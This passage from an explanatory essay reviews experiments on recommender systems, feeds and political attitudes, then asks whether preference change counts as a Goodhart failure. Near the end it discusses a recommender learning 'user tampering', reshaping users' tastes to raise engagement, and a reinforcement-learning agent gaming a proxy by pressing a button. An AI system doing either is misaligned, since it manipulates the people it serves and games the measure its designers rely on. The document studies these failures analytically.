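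When prompted only to personalize, the models chose videos closer to what the person had been watching, and the top of the list became ideologically narrower. Two of the three models also moved conspiratorial or extremist videos up for people who had watched such videos before, but the third, which declines most explicitly partisan requests, did not. Adding instructions to broaden the range of views and demote extreme content substantially reduced these effects in all three models, and the lists still matched users' interests better than YouTube's own order did.

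The experiment measures only exposure, since nobody watched the videos. The labels are also rough. Human judges agreed with the software on only 62% of the videos it marked as problematic. Still, the experiment shows that personalization can narrow political exposure if its designers optimize for nothing else. Ghasemian and colleagues summarize recent audits of YouTube itself as finding no extremist rabbit holes and only very mild ideological narrowing, while the direction of any political skew remains in dispute.

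### What a null result on exposure leaves open

If an audit finds that a recommender shows people nothing more extreme than they would have chosen themselves, that is evidence against the recommender pushing them toward extreme content by showing them more of it. The recommender could still have changed their preferences in other ways.

In the running example, after ten visits of outrage clips, the reader values outrage at 9 and picks it every time. An auditor then copies the reader's history into a set of bots and watches what happens from visit 11. By then the app has started mixing in some reporting, so the bots that follow its recommendations see less outrage than the reader chooses. The auditor concludes that the app has a moderating effect and that the reader's preferences are the main cause of what the reader sees. Both conclusions are true from visit 11 onward, but the app created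 those preferences during the first ten visits.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues call the gap between the person's path and the recommender's path the user's "preference". The word is reasonable for their purpose, but they did not measure what people wanted or ask how they had come to want it. A bot can't acquire a taste, so bots alone can't detect an induced preference shift. After a burst of two to four far-right videos, people watched more partisan material than the recommender would have given them, which suggests that their interests had changed but doesn't show why.

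Studies that follow the same people for months come closer to measuring changes in taste. Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite two that found no average rise in people's viewing of radical videos over time. If YouTube had been steadily making its users' tastes more extreme, that average should have risen. An average over everyone could still miss a change in a group as small as the 0.6% who do most of the extremist viewing.

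A broad feed can also change what people want, as random feeds did in some of the simulations described earlier, so people's preferences may have changed even if their feeds haven't narrowed.

### Ratings that follow the prediction

Many sites also display a prediction, such as 4.5 stars, of how much a person will like an item. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) tested in the laboratory whether such a number works as an anchor, a starting value that pulls people's later judgments toward it.

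In their first experiment, about 200 people watched the same episode of a situation comedy and rated it from 1 to 5. The researchers also showed most of them a made-up rating, either 4.5 or 1.5, and presented it as the system's prediction of how they would rate the episode.

| When people saw the number, and how the researchers described the system | Average rating after seeing 4.5 | Average rating after seeing 1.5 |
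|---|---|---|
| Before the episode, ordinary system | 3.48 | 2.78 |
| After the episode, ordinary system | 3.43 | 2.88 |
| Before the episode, system in early testing | 3.08 | 2.83 |

People who saw no number gave the episode an average rating of 3.22. Seeing a number had a large effect with an ordinary system but no statistically detectable effect when the researchers said the system was still in early testing, so people weren't just repeating any number in front of them.

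In a second experiment, researchers raised or lowered a standard algorithm's real predictions by 1.5 points. Average ratings in the two groups differed by about half a point. In a third, 61 people rated jokes, and each point added to or subtracted from the prediction moved their ratings by about 0.35 points in the same direction.

Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that people's preference ratings are malleable, which does not establish that the preferences themselves are. A number shown after an episode moved ratings about as much as one shown before it, even though the later number couldn't have changed the experience of watching. Most likely, people were unsure what rating to give and took the number as a hint. The researchers did not check whether people who had seen a high number were more inclined to watch the show again. The same group later wrote in *Reducing Recommender Systems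 Biases* (2019) that recommendations also affect people's economic behavior, which is harder to explain by uncertainty about what rating to give.

Even if tastes stay the same, the effect distorts the data. Suppose a system predicts 4 for a film that someone would otherwise rate 3. If the result for jokes carries over, the person gives it about 3.35. The prediction then appears off by 0.65 points instead of 1, and the system trains on the inflated rating. As Pariser feared, the company's profile of this person has become partly self-fulfilling, although only the recorded rating has changed.

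### Two weeks of podcast recommendations

A large experiment on Spotify comes closer to testing taste, because the researchers kept observing people after the recommendations had stopped. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) studied 852,937 subscribers in 17 countries who had never streamed a podcast on Spotify. For two weeks in the spring of 2019, all of them saw a shelf of ten podcasts near the top of the app's home screen. Half saw podcasts that a model had chosen based on their music listening, and the others saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of their age group, gender and country.

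Personalization raised the number of people who tried a podcast by 36% and the number of streams per user by 29%. To measure variety, Holtz and colleagues used Shannon entropy,

−Σ *s*₍c₎ ln *s*₍c₎

where *s*₍c₎ is the share of a person's listening that goes to category *c*, such as comedy or true crime. Someone who listens only to comedy scores 0, and someone who splits their time evenly between comedy and news scores 0.69. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.5% lower in the personalized group. Listeners in that group also differed more from one another. Narrower listening for each person and larger differences between people are roughly what Pariser predicted, though for podcast categories and not for political views.

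The effect also appeared in parts of the app that the experiment hadn't changed. Streams that began outside the home screen, such as from a search or a person's library, rose by 10%, and the people who made them listened to slightly less varied podcasts. Holtz and colleagues suggest that recommendations may therefore be able to affect preferences. A simpler explanation is that people who liked a podcast's first episode might well have gone to the library or the search box for the next, because the shelf disappeared as soon as they streamed or followed a podcast. In that case, they had learned that the podcast existed, like the YouTube viewer in the earlier example who finds a new channel.

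The researchers then observed both groups for another eleven weeks. The differences in streaming and in variety shrank quickly, and some vanished. If the recommendations had given people new tastes, at least part of the difference should have lasted.

This is the most direct evidence here on whether a change in recommendations has a lasting effect on people, and it suggests that this one did not. But the treatment was very mild. Each person saw ten fixed suggestions for two weeks at most, and the treatment ended at their first podcast. Holtz and colleagues say that longer exposure might have different effects. In the following months, Spotify also varied how often it showed podcasts on the home screen, which affected how much people streamed. We can't infer much from this result about someone who has used a personalized feed every day for ten years.

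### Why studies disagree about narrowing

The Spotify data also support opposite answers to whether recommendations broaden what people hear, depending on who is counted. Personalization reduced variety by 11.5% among people who listened to podcasts but increased it by 21% among all participants. Variety was measured as entropy, which is 0 both for someone who listens to nothing and for someone who listens only to comedy. Personalization led more people to start listening, and many of them scored above 0, which raised the figure for all participants.

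The figure for listeners may also be misleading, because the personalized group included people who would not otherwise have listened, and they may have had narrower tastes to begin with. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect separately for people who would have streamed something under either kind of recommendation. Among them, variety fell by 11.3%, so the extra listeners don't explain all of the difference.

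Other experiments differ even in the direction of the effect. Holtz and colleagues contrast their results with those of Lee and Hosanagar (2019), who found that a recommender left the variety of each person's consumption unchanged or slightly higher but made people's combined consumption less varied. The simulated shoppers described earlier behaved in much the same way. Holtz and colleagues mention that the two studies differed in their algorithms, settings and measures. Lee and Hosanagar counted products, while Holtz and colleagues counted categories. Someone who buys five crime novels instead of one is consuming more products but no more categories.

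Whether a recommender makes people more alike probably also depends on what it is compared with. Spotify's control group got the most popular podcasts, which pushes people toward the same few programs, so almost any personalization would make listeners less alike by comparison. Lee and Hosanagar studied the introduction of a recommender where there had been none. If people had been finding products by themselves, even a personalized recommender could steer many of them to the same ones.

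## Experiments on feeds and political attitudes

The podcast experiment recorded what people listened to, but most of the large experiments on social media feeds have measured political attitudes, such as how warmly people feel toward the other party. These attitudes aren't preferences for content. The news app's reader could come to value outrage clips at 9 without changing any political opinion, or could change their mind about a policy after one good report and still value reporting at 6. So an effect on attitudes, or the lack of one, doesn't establish whether the feed changed people's tastes.

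Some of these experiments also recorded behavior that is closer to a preference for content. The most useful measures are which accounts people chose to follow and whether they kept using the platform. How often they engaged with a given kind of post when they saw it is also informative.

The attitude researchers measure most often is affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other one. They usually ask people to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who rates their own party at 80 and the other at 20 has a gap of 60 points.

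### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

Around the 2020 US presidential election, academics and Meta employees jointly ran experiments on consenting users of Facebook and Instagram. The lead academics controlled the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. Three of the experiments changed people's feeds for three months.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced the default ranking on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological feed. Users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Facebook users also saw less uncivil content. The chronological feed did not significantly change users' political knowledge, their affective polarization or how far apart they were on issues.

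In another experiment, researchers removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), a summary from IDDP, a research institute at George Washington University, reports that these people saw much less political news, clicked less and knew less about the news as a result. The researchers detected no effect on beliefs or opinions.

The third experiment, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), tested the filter bubble most directly. It lowered the ranking of everything from friends, pages and groups whose politics matched the user's. The 23,377 participants included a control group with ordinary feeds. Like-minded sources supplied 53.7% of what the control group saw and 36.2% for the treated group. More than half of the difference went to sources with no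 clear leaning, and the share from the other side rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%.

Nyhan and colleagues tested eight attitudes, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims, and detected no change in any of them. Seven of the estimated effects were within 0.03 standard deviations (SD) of zero, and the eighth, on views of the candidates and voting, was 0.056 SD. They could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on all eight.

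The participants' engagement records are more relevant to taste. When people in the treated group saw a like-minded post, they were slightly more likely to engage with it than people in the control group. Their rate of comments and reshares was 0.13 SD higher, and their rate of clicks and likes was 0.04 SD higher. So three months of seeing less like-minded content doesn't seem to have reduced people's interest in it. The higher rates don't prove that their interest grew, because lowering the scores of like-minded posts removes the lowest-scoring ones first, and those that still reached people were probably the most appealing.

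Andrew Guess, who led the first two experiments, told his university's school of public affairs that ranking substantially shapes what people see on the platforms (Princeton SPIA, 2023). He said the researchers had found limited evidence that it affects political attitudes or what people do off the platforms.

Critics have questioned whether the experiments tested Facebook's usual ranking. After the election, Meta took temporary emergency measures to limit false claims of voter fraud. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Bagchi and colleagues argued that these measures reduced the misinformation that the control group saw in the chronological-feed experiment. If they are right, readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary algorithm shows people less misinformation than a chronological feed does.

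The objection is strongest against that finding about exposure. It also means that the null result on attitudes comes from comparing a chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of the ranking, but it isn't evidence that the usual version would have changed attitudes. It probably matters less for the experiment on like-minded sources, because the emergency measures could affect the ranked feeds of both groups.

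Another objection, made in Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, is that the experiments weren't large enough to test whether social media has contributed substantially to the growth of polarization in the United States. The evaluation calculates that altering Facebook's ranking for a month and a half changed affective polarization by less than 0.03 SD, whereas polarization across the country has grown by 1.1 SD. If an effect of 0.03 SD every month and a half kept adding up, it would reach 1.1 SD in about four and a half years. That assumption is generous, since the effects of persuasion often fade, and the evaluation finds other reasons to doubt that social media contributed much.

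### One-sided recommendations on an imitation of YouTube

Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content instead of increasing it, for ethical reasons, and they warn that an increase might have a larger effect. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested an increase, but only for an average of 23 minutes. They built a website that resembled YouTube and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage, along with YouTube's recommendations for each. Four experiments on this site included 8,883 people.

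In the first three experiments, each person watched an opening video, picked the next from four recommendations and continued for up to five videos. A balanced recommender offered two videos from the same side as the last one and two from the other side, while a slanted recommender offered three from the same side and one from the other. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, and moderates started with one from a randomly chosen side.

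The slanted recommender raised the liberal share of videos watched by 6 percentage points among liberals and lowered it by 12 among conservatives. People who clicked at random would have shifted by about 12 points, so the change in recommendations is enough to explain the change in viewing.

The recommendations hardly changed people's attitudes. Liu and colleagues scored policy views from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and each experiment could reliably detect an effect of between 0.02 and 0.04. Most comparisons showed no effect. The two exceptions came from one experiment on the minimum wage, where slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and made moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative.

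In the fourth experiment, people watched fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage. Sequences that became more extreme had no more effect than sequences that stayed the same. Moderates did respond to which side the videos took, so the experiment could detect persuasion.

These results are good evidence that slanted recommendations don't quickly radicalize most people. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out effects from months or years of exposure, or effects on a small, susceptible group. They also didn't personalize the recommendations to each person's viewing history, so the experiments don't test part of what worried Pariser.

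### Changing how hostile the feed is

A feed can be one-sided without being hostile. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) selected posts by hostility instead of source. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as animosity toward the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. It flagged any post with at least four of them.

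Piccardi and colleagues recruited 1,256 American users of X for ten days in the summer of 2024. For the first three days, a browser extension recorded their feeds without changing them. Flagged posts made up 10.6% of what they saw. For the next seven days, the extension reranked the feeds of the treated groups. One experiment moved flagged posts far down the feed. The other added flagged posts that matched the user's politics, taken from other participants' feeds. The table compares each treated group with its own control group and gives 95% confidence intervals in parentheses.

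| | Flagged posts pushed down | Flagged posts added |
|---|---|---|
| People in the experiment | 727 | 529 |
| Flagged posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth toward the other party afterward (0–100) | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Anger while using the feed (0–100) | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |

The two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions by similar amounts, which makes a chance result less likely. But both intervals for warmth come close to zero, so the true effects could be very small. The effects on anger didn't show up in the survey taken the day after the reranking ended, which suggests that they faded quickly. That survey was too early to show how long the change in warmth lasted. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on how much people used X or how often they liked and reposted posts.

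*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings for up to six months, from September 2024 to February 2025. A browser extension changed Facebook, Reddit and X feeds together, but only on desktop computers. The first ranking promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and the second also demoted insults and outrage. The third replaced some political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans. The fourth substituted posts that a language model predicted both sides would value, and the fifth added news from credible outlets.

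Taken together, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, partly because people rated their own party lower. The ranking that demoted outrage and the one that added news each reduced the index by a little over 0.04 SD. Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on support for partisan violence, empathy for the other side, well-being or knowledge of the news.

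This evidence is less precise than the sample of 9,386 people suggests, because only 5,700 answered the survey before the election and 3,739 the one before the inauguration. The pooled effect on polarization is significant at the 5% level, but polarization is one of ten outcomes that the researchers had planned to test. The estimates for all five rankings were in the same direction. This is only somewhat reassuring, because the rankings share one control group, and an unusually polarized control group would make all five appear to reduce polarization.

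The new rankings reduced active use by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but raised it by 0.32 on X. People also reported slightly worse experiences on social media, mainly with the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes. Those rankings added posts from unfamiliar accounts to the feed, sometimes replacing posts that people may have valued.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

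In those experiments, researchers chose which posts to promote or demote. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) instead studied the ranking X itself used in the summer of 2023. X let people choose between that ranking and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. Of the 4,965 active American users in the experiment, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and the rest had been using the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues paid them to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks.

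This let researchers compare people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one with similar people who stayed on the chronological feed, and people who switched the other way with those who stayed on the algorithmic feed.

| Outcome | Chronological throughout | Switched to algorithm | Algorithm throughout | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
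| Shares Republican policy priorities (average score) | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Finds the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

People who switched to the algorithm ended up more conservative on questions about policy and current events than those who stayed on the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues combined all these questions into one index, which moved 0.12 SD in the conservative direction (95% interval: 0.04 to 0.21). A shift of that size would take someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile.

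Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The index moved by only 0.02 SD, in the conservative direction. Switching the algorithm on or off did not detectably affect partisanship or affective polarization. For people who switched it on, the estimated effect on the two combined was −0.004 SD.

The evidence of an effect therefore comes from the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, about a quarter of the sample. They were older than the other participants, used X more often, and were more likely to be white and college-educated. Among them, Republicans and independents seem to account for the shift, while Democrats' views hardly changed. Gauthier and colleagues caution that the sample is too small to test such differences reliably.

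Low statistical power can't explain why switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect, because that comparison included three times as many people as the comparison for switching it on. The published figures imply a 95% interval of about −0.03 to 0.06 SD for switching off. If switching off had reversed the effect of switching on, the estimate would have been near −0.12 SD.

#### Accounts that stay in the feed

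Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm has a lasting effect because it influences which accounts people follow. Compared with the chronological feed, it showed people more conservative posts, more posts by political activists and 58% fewer posts by news organizations. People who switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative activists, and they would continue to see those activists' posts even if they switched it off.

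The researchers checked this by looking at the chronological feeds of people in both groups, including people who were no longer using theirs. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm than in the feeds of those who had not (95% interval: 2.6 to 15.5). No such difference existed before the experiment. This is good evidence that several weeks of algorithmic ranking can change what a person sees after leaving it, though it comes from the small number of people who ran a browser extension at the end of the study.

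The experiment is weaker evidence that followed accounts kept people's attitudes in place. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned the feed, not the accounts, so the accounts and the attitudes could have changed separately. By their measure, only about one person in ten followed any conservative account, whichever feed they used. That seems too few to sustain a shift among everyone else. A simpler explanation is that people who have been persuaded of something don't change their minds back just because they see fewer posts about it. Researchers could test whether followed accounts sustain attitudes by randomly removing the newly followed accounts from some people's feeds.

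It is also unclear how many people were seeing the algorithmic feed for the first time. It was the default, so anyone using the chronological feed had chosen to leave it, and many of them had probably seen some version of the algorithm before. The ranking may have changed since then, or these people may react to it differently. The asymmetry remained after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but they acknowledge that they couldn't adjust for traits such as a desire for control, which might affect both the choice of feed and the response to it.

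#### What the followed accounts reveal about taste

Follows are this experiment's closest measure of a preference for content, because people choose whether to follow an account and do so to see more of its posts. But as with the YouTube viewer who discovers a channel, a new follow may mean only that the person has found something they would always have liked. To distinguish such discoveries from changes in preference, researchers could show everyone the same list of accounts, with sample posts, and ask which ones they wanted to follow.

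People who switched to the algorithm also scored 0.14 SD higher on an index of engagement with X than those who stayed on the chronological feed. This doesn't show that they had acquired a lasting taste for X, because they were still using the algorithm when they answered the questions. Posts in the algorithmic feed had on average almost five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, so the algorithmic feed may have been more entertaining.

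### Why the results differ

The table lists the experiments from shortest to longest, with the two reranking studies that targeted hostility or promoted constructive content alongside the others.

| Experiment | What changed | Length of the change | People | Effect on affective polarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | More one-sided recommendations | 23 minutes | 8,883 | No consistent effect |
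| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer or more hostile posts | 7 days | 1,256 | About 2 points in feelings toward the other party |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm switched on or off | 7 weeks | 4,965 | None detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues | A third less like-minded content | 3 months | 23,377 | None detected |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings | Up to 6 months | 9,386 | Gap 1.5 points smaller |

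Duration doesn't explain why some experiments found effects and others didn't. An effect appeared within a week in one experiment, but none appeared within three months in another. The effects also don't seem to build up steadily. Stray and colleagues' rankings ran for about 25 times as long as Piccardi and colleagues' but had a slightly smaller effect. The rankings differed, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't support the idea that small effects accumulate until they match the national trend.

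Statistical power explains only a little of the difference between the null and positive results. Nyhan and colleagues calculated that they could detect an effect of 0.019 SD on affective polarization, which is smaller than the 0.027 SD that Stray and colleagues found. If reducing like-minded content had worked as well as the alternative rankings, they would probably have seen it. Small samples are a bigger concern for the positive results, because when an experiment can barely detect an effect, the estimates that reach significance tend to be too large. The 2-point effect that Piccardi and colleagues found may well be an overestimate.

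The kind of content seems to matter more. A scientist who commented on Piccardi and colleagues' experiment for Science Media Centre Spain, which collects expert reactions to new research, pointed out that interventions that only adjust how much people see from each side often do little, while those that target animosity have a measurable effect. The changes in what people saw fit this explanation. Nyhan and colleagues greatly reduced like-minded content, but uncivil content fell only from 3.15% to 2.81% of what people saw, a drop of about one post a day. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, hostile political posts had made up more than a tenth of people's feeds, and nine tenths of those posts were removed. But hostility can't be the whole explanation, because one of the two most effective rankings in Stray and colleagues' experiment only added news.

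The platforms also differ in how political they are. About 7% of the content the typical Facebook user saw was political. On X, Gauthier and colleagues classified about half of the posts in their participants' feeds as political. Piccardi and colleagues, who excluded people who saw very little politics, classified about a third. The researchers used different definitions of political content, but the gap is large. Changing the ranking on X therefore changes much more of a person's political information than the same change on Facebook.

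The studies disagree less when we compare the same outcomes. Neither Gauthier and colleagues nor the Meta experiments found an effect on affective polarization. Gauthier and colleagues did find effects on policy priorities and views of current events, such as the war in Ukraine, and people may be easier to persuade on these topics. The Meta researchers did measure positions on issues, but only after reducing like-minded content or switching the algorithm off. Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect from switching it off.

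Gauthier and colleagues propose that the results from X and Facebook may differ because first exposure to an algorithmic feed has a lasting effect. Years of algorithmic ranking may already have changed Facebook's users by 2020, so that three months without it made no difference. But the experiments offer little independent support for this explanation. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that the effect they measured depended on how long people had been on Facebook. And Piccardi and colleagues changed the feelings of people who already used X's algorithmic feed, so long exposure evidently doesn't make every attitude permanent.

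### Effects on what people post

None of these experiments could measure how ranking changes what people post. Politicians, journalists and ordinary users notice which posts get attention and may write more like them. When researchers change the feeds of a few thousand people, writers have no reason to notice, so both groups in the experiment read posts written in response to the platform's usual ranking.

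Suppose that 10% of posts on a platform with a chronological feed are angry. The company introduces a ranking that favors angry posts, and writers produce more of them, until they make up 20% of all posts. A chronological feed now contains 20% angry posts and the ranked feed 30%. An experiment that randomly assigns people to one feed or the other finds a difference of 10 percentage points. But since the company introduced the ranking, the share of angry posts people see has risen by 20 points in the ranked feed and 10 points in the chronological feed, and the experiment can't detect the 10-point increase that both groups share.

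Stray and colleagues think that these incentives may matter even more than the direct effects they measured. They cite evidence that creators have changed their behavior in response to ranking algorithms, and they expect that polarization would fall further if a platform adopted one of their rankings for everyone. People who become less polarized may also share less polarizing content. A further reduction is plausible, but it is a prediction, and creators might instead learn to score well on the classifier without becoming any less hostile.

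Liu and colleagues note that their own work and nearly all other research on YouTube have the same limitation, because they take the existing videos as given. To measure the full effect, a company would have to change the ranking for whole communities whose members mostly read one another's posts, and compare them with other communities. Even then, a change in what people chose wouldn't necessarily mean that their tastes had changed. If a ranking encourages creators to make better outrage clips, viewers may watch more of them just because the clips are better.

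### Whether any system learned to shift attitudes

An algorithm can change people's attitudes without having learned to do so. It may promote posts because people engage with them, and those posts may happen to be persuasive. Or training may have favored a ranking partly because it changed people in ways that made them engage more. Only the second would be user tampering as defined earlier, and none of these experiments provides evidence of it.

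In three of the experiments, researchers designed the alternative rankings themselves. Liu and colleagues set the mix of recommendations by hand, while Piccardi and colleagues and Stray and colleagues used language models to select posts by rules written in advance. Stray and colleagues chose rankings that they hoped would reduce polarization, but none of the rankings learned from how people's attitudes changed.

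In the Meta experiments and the one by Gauthier and colleagues, researchers randomized who used algorithms trained on engagement. This design can establish how an algorithm affects people, but not why it ranks posts as it does. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi suggests that the change in attitudes may be a by-product of ranking for attention, because the most engaging political posts on that platform at that time were more often conservative. Gauthier and colleagues write that such effects may also depend on the preferences of a platform's owner. In that case, people would have introduced the slant, and the system would not have learned it from users' responses.

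To test whether a system had learned to shift attitudes, researchers would first check whether shifting them increases engagement. After an experiment like Gauthier and colleagues', they could give everyone the same feed and see whether the people who had become more conservative also used X more. If they didn't, training on engagement would have done little to reinforce the shift. Existing results don't settle this. Stray and colleagues' rankings reduced polarization and increased the time people spent on X, which gives little reason to think that polarization is necessary for engagement. But polarization changed so little that the new posts themselves probably account for the extra time.

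If users whose attitudes have changed did turn out to be more valuable, a company could train two versions of its ranker on the same data, one to maximize the next response and the other to maximize engagement over several months. It could then randomly assign users to the two versions and measure their attitudes. A larger shift under the long-horizon version would not prove that the extra shift came from rewarding engagement gained through changed attitudes, since that version might promote different posts for other reasons. The company would also have to train a third version that gets no credit for such engagement, as in a path-specific objective, and check whether the extra shift disappears.

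## Whether preference change is a Goodhart failure

Whether preference change is a Goodhart failure depends on which failures Goodhart's law covers and on what the target is. A company might blame the law if it optimized a measure and its recommender changed users' preferences, which it didn't intend. The usual remedy would be a measure that tracks the target more closely. But in the running example, engagement already equals the value the reader places on each visit at the time, so no other measure could track that value better.

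### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, say that a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They write the goal as a function *G*(*s*), which scores each state of the world *s*, and the proxy as another function, *M*(*s*). Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, illustrates their four variants with height as a proxy for basketball skill.

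| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest scores on an imperfect proxy also selects for error | A random person seven feet tall is probably a worse player than the best one, who is 6'3" |
| Extremal | The relationship between proxy and goal is different at extreme values | Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", needed leg braces to walk |
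| Causal | Someone acts on one of two correlated things, but this doesn't change the other | A person who wants to be taller takes up basketball |
| Adversarial | Someone with other goals exploits the proxy | Aspiring players lie about their height |

Suppose for now that the target is the news reader's original values. Ten outrage visits are then worth 40 and ten reporting visits are worth 60, while engagement is 75 for outrage and 60 for reporting.

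The simplest regressional model is *M* = *G* + noise, and the news app partly fits it. Engagement exceeds original value by 35 for outrage and by nothing for reporting, so a company that picks the feed with more engagement also picks the one with the larger gap. But *Goodhart Taxonomy* advises people who face only this problem to choose the highest-scoring option, because it is still the best bet. In the news app, that option is reliably the worse one, because the outrage feed, not noise, produces the gap.

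Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow the gap between the proxy and the goal to depend on the goal. They find that this doesn't change the nature of the effect if extreme values of both the goal and the gap are very rare. They also give an example in which the gap has a heavy tail, meaning enormous values are less rare, and people can optimize the proxy too far. A recommender that changed a few users' preferences enormously and most users' hardly at all might produce such a gap, but the studies described earlier did not measure how induced shifts vary across people.

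The extremal variant fits better. Engagement is a good guide to original values among readers who have seen few outrage clips, but optimizing it moves readers into a state where engagement is no longer a good guide. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this a change in regime. However, the proxy doesn't have to reach an extreme value. By a third straight outrage visit, the earlier clips have raised the reader's current value for outrage from its original 4 to 6, the same as for a reporting visit. The two visits therefore produce the same ordinary engagement, even though their original values differ.

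#### Acting on a cause

Ashton (2020), in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a clear example of the causal variant. A simulated dog wants to go for a walk in the sun. A high barometer reading predicts sunshine, but the dog can also press a button that sets the reading to high without changing the weather. Ashton trained two standard algorithms ten times each without letting them see the actual air pressure. In all ten runs, one algorithm, a form of Q-learning, learned to press the button when the reading was low and go out without a coat when it was high. The other learned in all ten runs to wait for a high reading, and earned about twice the reward.

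The dog acts on the proxy directly. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe acting on a shared cause of the goal and the proxy, and acting on an intermediary, a variable on the path from the goal to the proxy. If original values are the goal, preference change is an intermediary intervention:

original values → current values → engagement

Engagement normally reflects a user's original values because the user's current values are close to them. The outrage feed changes the current values, so engagement rises while the original values stay the same.

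*Goodhart Taxonomy* also gives a test for this variant. The failure should disappear if we look for cases where the proxy is already high instead of making it high. The news app passes this test, because a company that recruited readers who had always valued outrage at 9 would get the same high engagement while also satisfying their original values.

This is the best fit of the four, but it treats current values only as a step toward engagement. If those values are the target, the app acts on the target itself, and engagement rises because the target does. In the example of Ashton's dog, this would be like a button that made the dog enjoy rain.

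#### Someone else's goals

The adversarial variant of Goodhart's law needs a second agent. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models trained on an imperfect measure of quality, describes it as a policy actively manipulating the proxy. One subtype is the cobra effect, named after a story about colonial India in which officials paid for dead cobras and people started breeding them. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of it, the agent finds and changes a cause of the metric that the regulator had overlooked or treated as constant. A company that rewards its recommender for engagement and treats users' taste as constant is in a similar position to those officials.

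A recommender that had learned user tampering would therefore fit this variant well, but the myopic app that switched to outrage after three chance trials fits it badly because it had no strategy for raising later engagement. The cobra story also differs from the app's in that the officials wanted fewer cobras both before and after they offered the reward, whereas the news reader comes to want something else.

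### Whose values are the target

The results change if the company aims at something other than the reader's original values. Engagement is 75 for outrage and 60 for reporting in every row below.

| Target | Outrage | Reporting | Does engagement pick the better feed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reader's values at the time | 75 | 60 | Yes, and the scores match exactly |
| Original values | 40 | 60 | No |
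| Final values | 90 | 60 | Yes, but it understates the difference |
| Values the reader would have had with a feed of only reporting | 40 | 60 | No |
| Values the reader would have had with a feed that alternates between the two | 60 | 60 | Neither is better, but it favors outrage |

The row for final values shows how each feed scores under the values the reader ends up with. After ten outrage visits, the reader values every clip at 9 and would score ten reporting visits at only 60. After ten reporting visits, the reader would score ten outrage visits at 40. Either way, the reader is happy with the feed they got, so a company that surveyed its readers afterward would find that they approved of whichever feed it had chosen.

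Tastes in this example don't change by themselves, so the reader's original values give the same totals as the values the reader would have had with only reporting. Suppose instead that the reader would soon have tired of reporting anyway and valued it at 3. Original values would still favor reporting, but the values the reader would have had with only reporting would come to favor outrage, 4 to 3. A company that targeted original values would then blame the recommender for a change that would have happened without it.

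### The argument for a separate kind of failure

If the target is what the reader values at the time, the proxy and the target never part. One could argue from this that preference change isn't a Goodhart failure at all but a different kind of failure. The argument has four premises:

1. In a Goodhart failure, optimization makes a proxy stop tracking its target.
2. All four variants assume a target that stays put under optimization.
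3. A recommender can move its target, the user's current preferences, toward whatever raises the proxy.
4. This can be a failure even though the proxy still tracks the target.

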